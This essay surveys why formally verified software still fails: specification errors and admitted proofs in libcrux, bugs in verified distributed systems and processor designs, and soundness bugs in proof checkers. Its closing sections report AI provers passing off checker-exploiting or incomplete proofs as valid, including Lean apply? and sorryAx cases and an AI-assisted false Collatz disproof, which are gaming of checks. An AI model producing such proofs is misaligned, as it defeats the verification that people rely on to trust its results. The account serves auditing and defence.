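The first of these four is the wrong rounding constant. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits, and the recipient expands them again. The standard defines the expansion of a compressed number x as 3329x/2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before it divides and discards the remainder:

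$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

libcrux's specification added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). For d = 1 and x = 1, the standard gives (3329 + 1)/2 = 1665. The specification gives (3329 + 1664)/2 = 2496.5, which becomes 2496 when the remainder is discarded.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for four of the values, but not for d = 11, where the correct constant is 1024 and the mistake is small compared with the divisor, 2048:

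| d | Standard, x = 1 | libcrux specification, x = 1 | Inputs on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1665 | 2496 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | 208 | 312 | 16 of 16 |
| 5 | 104 | 156 | 32 of 32 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 1,024 of 1,024 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 640 of 2,048 |

Because of the error, a program that followed the specification would have decrypted roughly half of a message's bits incorrectly. ML-KEM represents a 0 bit by the number 0 and a 1 bit by 1665, about half of 3329. Encryption adds random noise, and the recipient decides which of the two values the result is closer to. The specification instead used 832 and 2496, which lie exactly at the edges of the ranges that decode to 0 and 1. A recipient decodes 832 as 0 but 833 as 1, so even the smallest noise in the wrong direction would flip the bit.

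No user ever saw this, because libcrux's Rust code had the right constant. The code was correct and the specification was wrong.

The second error is in the specification of encryption. To multiply its 256-coefficient polynomials quickly, ML-KEM converts them to another form with a number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and then converts the result back. The specification omitted the conversion back, so it added two polynomials in the ordinary form to a result that was still in the transformed one.

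A toy transform with two coefficients shows why this makes no sense. Suppose it turns (a, b) into (a+b, a−b), so that (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and the next step is to add (1, 0). Converting back first gives the right answer, (3, 1) + (1, 0) = (4, 1), whose transform is (5, 3). Adding without converting back gives (4, 2) + (1, 0) = (5, 2), which matches neither.

Here too, the Rust code and the English comment above it were correct, but the formal statement attached to the code repeated the mistake in the specification.

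A proof that the code matched the specification would have exposed both errors, because no one can prove that a function returning 1665 equals one returning 2496. But the file that should have linked the code to the specification was on a list of modules whose proofs F\* admitted, meaning it accepted them without checking, so nothing ever compared the two. Both errors date from the first version of the specification, in August 2024, and lasted about 18 months.

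The code did not contain the specification's two errors, so anyone trying to complete the proofs would have got stuck and looked for the reason. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition, but that would be true only if the code had contained the same errors. Running the specification as a program on the standard's test data would have found both errors with less work.

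### A false statement in an admitted proof

The third error was in a proof. One function in libcrux unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, from a sequence of bytes. Its proof included a false lemma (an intermediate statement) that every result fits in a single bit and is therefore 0 or 1. The author had probably copied the lemma from the function that unpacks 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the 1 to 12.

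The running code was again correct. A later statement in the same file gave the correct limit of 12 bits, but its proof relied on the false lemma. The limit follows from that lemma, because a number that fits in one bit also fits in twelve, but the proof did not establish it, since anything can be proved from a false statement.

F\* would have rejected the lemma if it had checked it. Symbolic Software traced the reasons it did not:

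1. Cryspen's build system admitted the proofs in files that took a long time to check, unless someone switched on an option. This file was one of them.
2. In that mode, the tactic for these functions, a small program that searches for proofs, accepted every goal without trying to prove it.
3. None of the automatic tests in the repository switched the option on.

Each of these saves developers from waiting for slow proofs every time they change a line. Cryspen (2025) had presented a tactic that could automatically prove all 24 hand-optimized versions of libcrux's packing and unpacking functions. The tactic is useful only if developers run it in the mode that checks its proofs. The false lemma was added in March 2025, in a change meant to remove admitted proofs from the file.

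Cryspen's table of verification results listed the file as fully verified, with a "yes" for correctness, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "lax", meaning only partly checked. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that all the code must be reverified before the developers accept any proposed change. This is compatible with Symbolic Software's findings only if an admitted file counts as reverified.

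The fourth error was in axioms about AVX2, a set of Intel instructions that work on several numbers at once. Proofs about code that uses these instructions rely on axioms that describe what each one does. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, the axiom for multiplication defined the result as the first number times itself instead of times the second, so 3 × 5 would be 9. A proof that depended on this axiom could not be trusted, even if F\* had checked it in full.

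It is less clear how much of libcrux had admitted proofs. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports that 58.4% of the ML-KEM code had checked proofs and that all the proofs for the version optimized for 64-bit Arm were admitted. It does not explain how the percentage was calculated.

### Had anyone found a bug in verified code?

On 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi published his first findings, Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. He added that he would be very interested in any bug that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software replied with the two specification errors and the false lemma.

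The two sides use "verified code" differently. For Bhargavan, a bug in verified code would mean that a program does the wrong thing even though F\* has checked its proof. Kobeissi found no such bug in ML-KEM and confirms that the Rust code was correct. But he counts the specification and the proofs as part of what Cryspen called verified, and those contained errors.

Bhargavan has the better case on the narrow question. The code that unpacks ML-KEM's numbers had no checked proof, so strictly speaking it was not verified, and the errors do not contradict him. But Cryspen had told users in its own table that the code was verified. Someone choosing a library has to rely on such tables, since few people will read the build files to see which proofs run.

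The post did explain many of libcrux's limits. Bhargavan described the library as young and not yet fully verified. He acknowledged two of the recent bugs, the SHA-3 fallback and one that Symbolic Software identifies as the key-generation fault. He did not mention hpke-rs, which had the repeated nonces and the missing check on X25519.

### The dispute over disclosure

Kobeissi had sent Cryspen four fixes in early February as pull requests, which are public proposals to change the code. He published his findings within about two days. He says Cryspen closed the requests, called the disclosures irresponsible, blocked his account and then applied his fixes without crediting him. Cryspen rated the repeated nonces as medium severity, while he considered them critical.

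A public fix reveals a flaw to attackers before users have had time to update. Cryspen's *Security Policy*, which seems to date from about the same time, asks people to report vulnerabilities privately and warns that the company will close public reports. Symbolic Software replies that each of its reports came with a tested fix, and that Cryspen had publicly thanked others who reported bugs the same way.

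Kobeissi's complaint about advisories is stronger. Automatic tools warn developers about known vulnerabilities in the libraries they use, but only if someone has published an advisory. Cryspen issued none for the November fault. An outside developer, Joe Birr-Pixton, filed one, and Cryspen asked for it to name the small internal package that contained the bug rather than the packages that people install directly. Naming the internal package is technically correct, but it could leave users without a clear warning. GitLab now lists the advisory under the ML-KEM package as well.

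When Kobeissi tried to file advisories for some of the new bugs, a RustSec maintainer closed his requests, according to flyingpenguin, which openly takes his side. In late March, Cryspen submitted its own advisories with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed, and RustSec published them.

By then Cryspen had begun to rewrite its documentation to show what the proofs covered. From February 2026 it also promised an advisory for every release that fixes a bug, reasoning that any bug in a cryptographic library may be a vulnerability. According to Symbolic Software, the developers fixed the two ML-DSA faults on 4 March and credited the discoverer both times.

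Both sides have commercial interests. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs, with benchmarks that show hpke-ng ahead in 43 of 62 comparisons. Cryspen's business depends on customers' trust in verification. Cryspen's *EIC Transition Project* describes a European grant to build Spectrum, a set of tools to help developers verify software with AI coding agents. These interests probably influenced the tone of the argument, but they don't affect whether 1664 is the right constant.

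Kobeissi has since examined hax and argues in *Verification Facade* (2026) that its translation from Rust into F\* can make a proof cover less than it appears to.

### Further bugs in Cryspen's libraries

In March 2026, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* reported five more bugs in related projects. TLS is the protocol that protects web connections. One project's code for checking ECDSA signatures expected each of a signature's two numbers to fill exactly 32 bytes. The usual encoding adds a zero byte in front of a number whose first bit is 1, so that it isn't read as negative. About half of these numbers need the extra byte, so both fill exactly 32 bytes in only about a quarter of signatures, and the code rejected the other 75%. Anyone who used the code to connect to a few servers would have noticed, which suggests that few people had used it.

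Bertie, a TLS implementation that researchers had studied with formal verification, did not check who had issued a server's certificate or which website the certificate was for. An impostor could therefore create its own certificate and set up an encrypted connection while posing as the real site. A proof that the handshake keeps its keys secret gives little protection to a user who shares those keys with an impostor.

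libcrux also had new advisories, most of them about code close to the hardware or about additions to the proved core:

- RustSec's *Incorrect Output of Incremental Portable SHAKE API* (2026) describes a function that produces a long random-looking output in pieces. If a program asked for more than one block at a time, the function discarded the first one.
- RustSec's *Potentially Incorrect Output of Constant-Time Swap/Select on Aarch64* (2026) concerns hand-written assembly code for Arm that had to check whether an 8-bit number was 0. The instruction compared all 32 bits of a register, and the other 24 could contain anything. With leftover data there, a 0 could look like 256, and the code would make the wrong choice.
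- Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41337* (2026) describes a fault in the AVX2 version of ML-DSA's verifier. An attacker who had created a malicious public key could make the verifier accept an invalid signature.

The ML-DSA fault could matter most for Bhargavan's claim. The advisory has no information on whether the faulty function had a checked proof. If it did, there would be incorrect code inside libcrux's verification boundary, perhaps because the description of an AVX2 instruction was wrong. Otherwise, the fault lies outside that boundary, like the other nine.

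### AWS's libraries

Amazon Web Services' cryptographic library, AWS-LC, includes arithmetic routines from s2n-bignum, a collection of assembly code with proofs in HOL Light. The company extended this approach to ML-KEM in mlkem-native, an open-source project. According to Kostic and Chapman, the new code runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier implementations on Amazon's own Arm processors. Some of this speed comes from SLOTHY, an optimizing program that rearranged the Arm assembly code. The proof covers the rearranged code, so it doesn't depend on SLOTHY being correct.

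Amazon Web Services (2026) lists 191 proofs of memory and type safety for ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA, covering the C code around these routines. They come from CBMC, a tool that translates C functions into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any input could cause, for example, a read outside an array. If someone wrote a wrong limit into the C code for checking signatures, as happened in libcrux, these proofs would still succeed, and developers would have to find the mistake through testing or review.

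The assembly proofs need no trusted translation like the one from Rust to F\*, but they still depend on a model of the processor's instructions and on a specification of each routine.

Kobeissi compared AWS's verified code with libcrux and found the same five types of failure in both, but he reports that the developers manage them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary of the comparison, AWS states that its proofs cover only parts of its libraries, checks the proofs automatically after every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what has been proved on each platform. A false lemma like the one in libcrux would fail the first automatic check. A wrong constant in a specification could survive if the code made the same mistake, so these practices help much more with admitted proofs than with bad specifications.

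Kobeissi also proposes a way for outsiders to check such claims with ordinary text-search tools:

1. Search the source and the build files for code that the proofs exclude and for modules that the build admits.
2. Compare the specification with the published standard, especially its constants, its sequence of steps and its limits on values.
3. Make sure that the proof obligations reach the solver.
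4. Compare the documentation with what the build really does.

Only the second step requires knowledge of cryptography. The other three would have revealed that the ML-KEM proofs were admitted although the documentation listed them as complete.

### Bugs caught before release and proofs written by AI

Public bug reports give a one-sided picture of verification because they omit bugs that proofs exposed before the code shipped. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) relays Apple's account of one such bug, found through its proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA in corecrypto, the cryptographic library on more than 2.5 billion active devices. An early version of the ML-DSA code lacked a step, so in rare cases numbers could go outside their expected range and produce wrong output. Ordinary tests would probably have missed this. Apple fixed the code before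 releasing it, so the bug would not appear in an auditor's count of vulnerabilities.

The thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs do not show whether verification made these libraries better or worse than others. Nobody has audited a comparable unverified library with the same effort, and nobody outside Cryspen knows how many bugs the proofs prevented.

Developers sometimes admit proofs, accepting claims without proving them, partly because finishing the proofs takes so much work. AI-written proofs have reduced that work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which writes proofs for existing cryptographic libraries without changing their running code. People supply descriptions of what the main functions should do and a set of trusted facts, and the AI writes the rest. It finished one library in 11.4 hours for $467. The designers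 expected the AI to look for shortcuts, so where they can, they block false successes with automatic checks instead of asking it not to cheat.

In one of the two libraries, the proof covers only the portable code, so errors like those in libcrux's SHA-3 fallback and AVX2 verifier could still occur in the versions that use special processor instructions.

Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by AI, follows s2n-bignum in using only assembly code and has Lean proofs for six processor families. It has no C code without a correctness proof, but its proofs depend on an accurate model of each processor family.

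In the largest such project so far, described in *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's main library from its unmodified 64-bit Arm machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, and Lean's core checked every proof against specifications that people had approved. Neither a lemma assumed without proof nor a compiler error could go unnoticed in the code that the proofs cover.

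People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of processor instructions. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is enough text that a single wrong line, like the one with the rounding constant in libcrux's specification, could go unnoticed.

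## Studies that compare several verified systems

Most of the known flaws in CompCert, seL4 and libcrux were outside the code with checked proofs. But these systems have different histories, and different people counted their bugs in different ways. A few researchers have instead applied the same method to several systems.

### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on a group of servers that exchange messages over a network. IronFleet uses the Multi-Paxos protocol and Verdi uses Raft. Both protocols make the group behave like a single server even if some of its members crash. Chapar stores data and has a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, under which a client that can see a reply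 can also see the message it answers.

The researchers read the code, ran it on a network and a file system that they made misbehave, and checked each system for the bugs they had found in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols and found none. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Place | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
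| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The interface code connects the proved code to the operating system and the network. Of the 11 bugs found in it, five involved communication, three involved files, and three involved limits on memory or message size. Nine of them made a server crash or hang. Some lost data or returned wrong results, and one let a client hide extra commands inside a request. IronFleet has the fewest unverified parts of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs in its interface code.

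One of Verdi's bugs affected servers restarting after a crash. The proof assumes that such a server gets back its earlier state, but the code that restores it is unverified. This code writes each event to a log on disk. After every 1,000 events it saves a snapshot of the whole state and empties the log. Suppose a server crashes after 1,500 events:

1. The snapshot holds the state after event 1,000, and the log holds the last 500 events.
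2. The server restarts and asks the operating system to open the snapshot file.
3. The request fails for a passing reason, such as too many open files.
4. A server that crashes before event 1,000 has no snapshot yet, so the code takes any failure to mean that there is none. It starts from an empty state and applies only the 500 events in the log.

The server has now lost the effects of the first 1,000 events, and it answers its clients without reporting an error. The snapshot is still on the disk, but the server may overwrite it.

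Another of Verdi's bugs involved a recursive function that Coq generated from verified code. The leading server uses this function to list the entries that a server has missed when it falls behind, and each recursive call uses some stack memory. If a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack and crashed, and the same could then happen to the other servers in turn. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface bug, but it could equally count as a gap in the model, because the proof did not account for stack memory.

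For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of the 555 reports, 12 concerned the protocol, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many users who report bugs. Even so, the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs helped, because new prototypes would normally have more such bugs than software that people have used for years.

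Protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the reports. Storage on individual servers accounted for 230 reports and management tools for 160, together 70% of the total. Verifying only the protocol would prevent some bugs that are very hard to find, but users would still run into most of the others.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of test tools called PK, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool imitates troublesome things that a real operating system or network may do, such as delivering a packet twice or writing only part of a file before a crash. Others test Verdi's interface code separately from the proved code, which leaves much less code to test. Detecting 13 of these bugs does not show how well PK would work on a new system, because its developers designed it with them in mind.

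### Specifications that allow too much

A network can deliver the same request twice, and a client may repeat a request if it gets no answer. If the request is to add 1 to a counter that stands at 0, a server that executes both copies leaves the counter at 2. IronFleet's code detects and skips repeated requests, but its specification does not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allows a single operation to take the counter to any value.

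IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They had proved linearizability, which roughly means that clients see the results a single server would give, and in their view linearizability does not require skipping repeated requests. They already knew that the specification left this out, and they added a code comment to make that clear. The two sides agree on what the proof covers but disagree on what users would expect it to cover, much as Kobeissi and Bhargavan did over libcrux.

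The specification bug in Chapar was a simple mistake in an example program that was supposed to check that a client who can see a post can also see the photo uploaded before it. Instead, the program checked that the post was not empty. It reached this check only if the post contained the word "Uploaded", so the check could never fail. Sosso and colleagues found similar mistakes in the CLEVER benchmark. In one specification, an "or" in place of an "and" cancelled the requirement that the result be the longest element.

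PK includes a tool that helps find such gaps by disabling random pieces of a program and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. Fonseca and colleagues tried the tool on three IronFleet functions. It needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third to produce a version that still passed but no longer skipped repeated requests.

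In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) focused on specifications. Their methods include automatically changing a specification and writing proofs that test whether it means what its author intended. They examined 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems, and found ten bugs, with at least one in each of the six systems. The sample is small, but it suggests that a general review like Fonseca and colleagues' can miss specification bugs that a dedicated search would find.

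### A build tool that ignored a crash

The most serious of the tool bugs was in NuBuild, the program that verifies and builds IronFleet. NuBuild runs a verifier called Dafny on each source file, and Dafny relies on the automatic prover Z3. If Z3 crashes, Dafny prints a summary with the number of errors found in the program, then a message reporting the crash. Dafny does not count the crash as an error, so the summary can report 0 errors. When it did, NuBuild stopped reading there and built the program as if the proof had succeeded.

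A packaging mistake made this much worse. The IronFleet download contained a 64-bit version of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not run. NuBuild therefore accepted any program, even one containing a plainly false statement. Users saw no warning, and the build took about as long as usual. IronFleet's developers fixed NuBuild by making it check for the crash message first.

The third tool bug appeared when a user interrupted verification on Linux or macOS. Dafny reported that it had verified the files and found no errors, although it had not finished.

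None of the three bugs was in the part of the tools that checks proofs. Developers can catch faults like NuBuild's by running the tools on a program that should fail verification and confirming that it does. The same test would have revealed that libcrux's build accepted some proofs without checking them.

### Newer tests of verification tools

Recent studies have tested the verification tools themselves. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) describes a fuzzer for the VerCors verifier and lists the errors it exposed. A verifier crash usually only wastes the user's time, but IronFleet's build tool reported a crash as a success.

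*Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) looks for false reports of success in Boogie, the tool that connects Dafny to Z3. The testers generated programs and ran each one according to a formal definition of Boogie's language. Any program that Boogie accepted but that failed when run would have revealed a soundness bug in Boogie, and they found none. This is reassuring about Boogie but much less so about Z3, which has had known soundness bugs, because exposing those takes specially constructed formulas that this method is unlikely to produce.

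*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that a fuzzer called Equifuzz exposed several soundness bugs in major commercial equivalence checkers, which compare a hardware design with a C program that describes what the design should do. Engineers rely on these tools when they approve a chip design. The vendors have since fixed the bugs. The essay's author, who helped find them, is still not convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice.

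Fonseca and colleagues give a reason for such doubts. A soundness bug leads to a faulty program only if the program also contains a mistake that the bug makes the verifier miss. Two unrelated errors will seldom match in this way. NuBuild's bug was more dangerous than most because it hid every mistake.

Type checkers can have soundness bugs too, including Rust's, which libcrux relies on for memory safety. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) cites an earlier study of 301 bugs in the Rust compiler, 22 of which made the type checker accept programs it should have rejected. Existing testing tools for the compiler had found crashes but no soundness bugs. Soundness bugs are harder to notice than crashes because the tester has to know that an accepted program should have been rejected. Comparing versions of the compiler does not help much, because most of these bugs persist from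 one version to the next.

### Two isolation designs for small processors

Sancus and VRASED are research designs that add security features to a small, simple processor for embedded devices. Sancus runs sensitive programs in enclaves, protected areas of memory that other software cannot read or change. VRASED lets a device show a remote computer what software it contains. Both had security proofs. In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) looked for ways to attack the real implementations and found many, all of which broke proven properties.

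Bognar and colleagues divide the causes into differences between the model and the implementation, attacker abilities that the model omitted, and errors in the reasoning. Van Bulck's talk *Beyond the Surface* (2024), which also cited later work on Sancus, put the total at more than 16 mismatches and omissions across the two designs. *Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) lists seven differences between model and implementation that the 2022 study found in Sancus.

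One of the seven concerns timing. An attacker who interrupts an enclave could learn which instruction it was executing from how long the processor takes to respond. Sancus adds a delay that is meant to keep the response time constant. The delay is based on the model's assumption that no instruction takes more than six clock cycles, but one takes seven. The delay cannot hide the extra cycle unless the processor's designers raise the limit.

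The most sophisticated attacks include a new side channel that uses direct memory access, which seL4's proofs also leave out.

Flaws of this kind can spread, because other researchers build on proved designs. At least three later designs, RATA, APEX and PURE, rely on VRASED's security arguments. Bognar and colleagues demonstrated one attack on APEX and warned that other attacks might also work on the derived designs.

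Busi, Focardi and Luccio built a tool that searches for such differences automatically. It runs many sequences of instructions on a simulated Sancus processor, builds a model from the responses, and checks whether an attacker could tell two values of a secret apart. The tool rediscovered six of the seven known differences but missed the seventh, which requires several enclaves, because it could create only one. It also confirmed that the patches for those six worked, and it found two new differences. In both, the processor restarted where the formal model specifies an exception, an error that the attacker's code can handle.

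The natural solution was to make the processor follow the model, but the model was wrong as well. Its main theorem is that the power to interrupt an enclave never helps an attacker tell two enclaves apart. Busi, Degano and colleagues, in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, a 2024 workshop paper, give a counterexample in which a secret decides between two paths:

- On one path, the enclave executes two harmless instructions of one cycle each, then a forbidden one of four cycles.
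- On the other, it immediately executes a forbidden instruction of six cycles.

Both paths cause an exception after six cycles, so an attacker who cannot interrupt the enclave sees no difference. An attacker who can interrupt it early sees that the interrupt is handled first on one path and the exception is handled first on the other.

This flaw was in the proved result itself, unlike any of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems. However, the designers had written the proof on paper, and it had not been machine-checked. Busi, Degano and colleagues therefore recommend machine-checked proofs for such designs.

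Bognar and colleagues chose these two designs to study the gap between proofs and real systems, so their results do not show how common such gaps are. But the processor has no cache and executes instructions predictably, which should make it much easier to model than a phone or server processor.

### The survey of deployed systems

The distributed systems and the embedded designs were research prototypes. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues looked for verified software in use in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2026), the journal version of their 2023 survey. They searched the literature and also sent out a questionnaire, because many industrial projects never publish a paper. By October 2021 they had 65 candidates, of which 32 met their criteria, and they discuss 11 in detail. They could confirm that 21 of the 32 were still in use or under development.

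A system counted as deployed if there was strong evidence that several users used it in production, or if it was publicly available on the web. The second condition admits research software that few people may use.

The survey lists functional correctness among the proved properties of 19 of the 32 systems. Four compilers have proofs that they preserve a program's meaning. The survey lists only security properties for six systems, and safety or similar properties for the other three.

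The survey gives the effort for 24 of the systems. The median is two person-years, but the range is enormous:

| System | Purpose | Thousands of lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCon | Managing academic conferences | 15.2 | 0.25 |
| HACL* | Cryptography | 31 | Less than 1 |
| CompCert | Compiling C | 135 | 6 |
| seL4 | Operating-system kernel | More than 10 | 31.2 |
| iFACTS | Air traffic control | 250 | More than 50 |
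| Sizewell B | Nuclear power station | 150 | 250 |

These figures are a poor guide to the effort per line, because the projects proved different properties and the line counts probably do not measure the same thing. seL4's figure is close to the size of its C code alone, while CompCert's appears to include a large amount of proof.

The survey also cannot be used to calculate how often verified systems fail. Huang and colleagues describe each project under ten headings, including tools, effort and lessons, but none covers faults found after release. For commercial systems that are not public, they had to rely on documents, often written by the developers, or on interviews with the developers.

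Without such figures for both verified and unverified software, it is hard to know how much of a clean record is due to a proof. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) illustrates the problem with a project that adds proofs to a widely used library that its developers had already tested thoroughly. The proofs have exposed no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but they have led to fixes for wrong results from some instructions that shift several numbers at once, and for missing or misleading safety information for programmers.

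This library's code apparently had few memory errors before it was verified, so the proofs might have received too much credit if nobody had found one afterwards. Rust is designed to prevent such errors, so code in other languages may gain more from a proof, as seL4's C code did.

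## Attacks on the proof checkers

NuBuild's bug was in a build tool, but a fault in a proof checker's core would affect every system whose proofs depend on that checker.

### Why checkers have a small core

In Isabelle and HOL Light, the core is the only code that can create a theorem, and the programming language enforces this. Rocq and Lean treat each statement as a type and each proof as an expression of that type, so the core is a type checker. In either design, a faulty proof-search tool can't create a false theorem unless the core has a soundness bug.

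*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, explains that someone can use a bug in Lean's core to make the core certify `False`, a statement that is never true. A careless axiom can also let a user prove `False`, but in that case the core works correctly and the user's assumption is at fault.

One contradiction is enough to prove everything. Suppose a checker has accepted both P and "not P". From P it follows that "P or Q" is true, whatever Q is. Since P is also false, Q must be true. Arithmetic shows the same thing. libcrux's specification once gave 2496 where the ML-KEM standard gives 1665. Starting from 0 = 1, multiply both sides by 831 to get 0 = 831, then add 1665 to both sides:

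$$0 = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 = 831 \;\Rightarrow\; 1665 = 2496$$

A checker that accepts 0 = 1 would therefore accept a proof that the wrong constant is right.

Even a perfect core checks only the statement it receives. Schmalz pointed out on the Isabelle mailing list that a user can configure Isabelle to read "False" as "True", so `False` appears to have been proved.

### About one critical bug a year

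Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. A number of these bugs were in the check that every recursive function terminates. For example, a function loop(n) could be declared to return a proof of any statement, with "return loop(n)" as its whole definition. It would run forever and return nothing, but if the core accepted it as terminating, it would count as a proof of that statement, even a false one.

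Other bugs were in the fast evaluators that Coq's core uses for long calculations. One evaluator mishandled data types with more than 255 constructors (the basic ways to build a value), which made it possible to prove `False`. CompCert's proof uses one of these evaluators directly in a few places.

Monniaux and Boulmé think that bugs in Coq hardly threaten CompCert. CompCert's developers have no wish to exploit one on purpose, and Coq's official list rates each bug by whether someone could exploit it by accident. To do harm by accident, a developer would have to trigger the bug unknowingly, in a proof that looked innocent to readers. The proof would also have to let through a faulty optimization that failed too rarely for tests to reveal it.

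The bug records of CompCert and seL4 support this argument, since neither includes a flaw traced to the proof checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that Isabelle, which checked seL4's proofs, has had soundness bugs too. But the argument assumes that the person writing the proof wants it to be valid.

### AI provers that exploited a loophole

Developers often train AI provers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever Lean accepts its proof, so a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug involving `apply?`, a Lean command that normally suggests the next step of a proof. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the bug could make an unfinished proof pass. At least three of the proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it.

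This bug was in Lean's front end, which turns source text into proofs for the core. The unfinished proofs still depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean inserts where a proof is missing, so anyone who listed the proofs' axioms would have seen it.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) did this for every proof that a small version of the same model appeared to have found for 659 competition problems:

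| Search budget | Apparent solutions | Depended on `sorryAx` | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |

Only one of the five solutions that the larger budget seemed to add was genuine. At that budget, a more elaborate search method produced 11 more false proofs than this one. The model need not have planned to deceive, because a search that stops at whatever Lean accepts will sometimes stop at a proof that relies on a bug.

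### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1, published on 22 July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's core with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file. Many proof-writing tools are metaprograms. The developers did not consider the bug a new danger because a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the core already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

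They recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. It processes the untrusted files in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run code. It then compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and allows only a short list of axioms. The bug Hulin found did not affect comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody had found an exception. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

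On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Their postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains the missing check. Some data types contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are stored in a list. The core handles these by generating a simpler auxiliary type. During this step, an argument that the type's contents did not use disappeared before the core had checked it, so an invalid expression could pass.

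Lean's front end does check such arguments, so an ordinary source file would have produced an error. The false proof used a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the core. Comparator could not stop this attack because the exported data still contained the invalid definition, which comparator passed to the same faulty core.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a security advisory from 2 August, credits Gopinathan with discovering the bug and states that no stable release contained the fix. It also presents nanoda's acceptance of the proof as evidence that independent checking could not stop this flaw. But according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2, dated 28 July, Kumar discovered the bug, version 4.32.2 fixed it, and nanoda never had it. The release notes are the better source, since Lean's developers wrote them and the postmortem explains how the proof got past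 nanoda. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* also gives 4.32.2 as the fixed version.

The advisory quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, warning that this is "going to keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting soundness bugs.

### What independent checkers can catch

nanoda accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug. It did check the argument that Lean's core skipped, but it failed to verify a name inside one kind of expression. The proof put an expression of that kind in the place that Lean's core never checked. Either program would have rejected the proof if its own bug had been fixed.

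Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed in Bailey's checker a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

Lean's developers encourage people to write more checkers. In June 2026, they listed nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn alongside the official core, and argued that disagreements between checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives general readers the same reasoning, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

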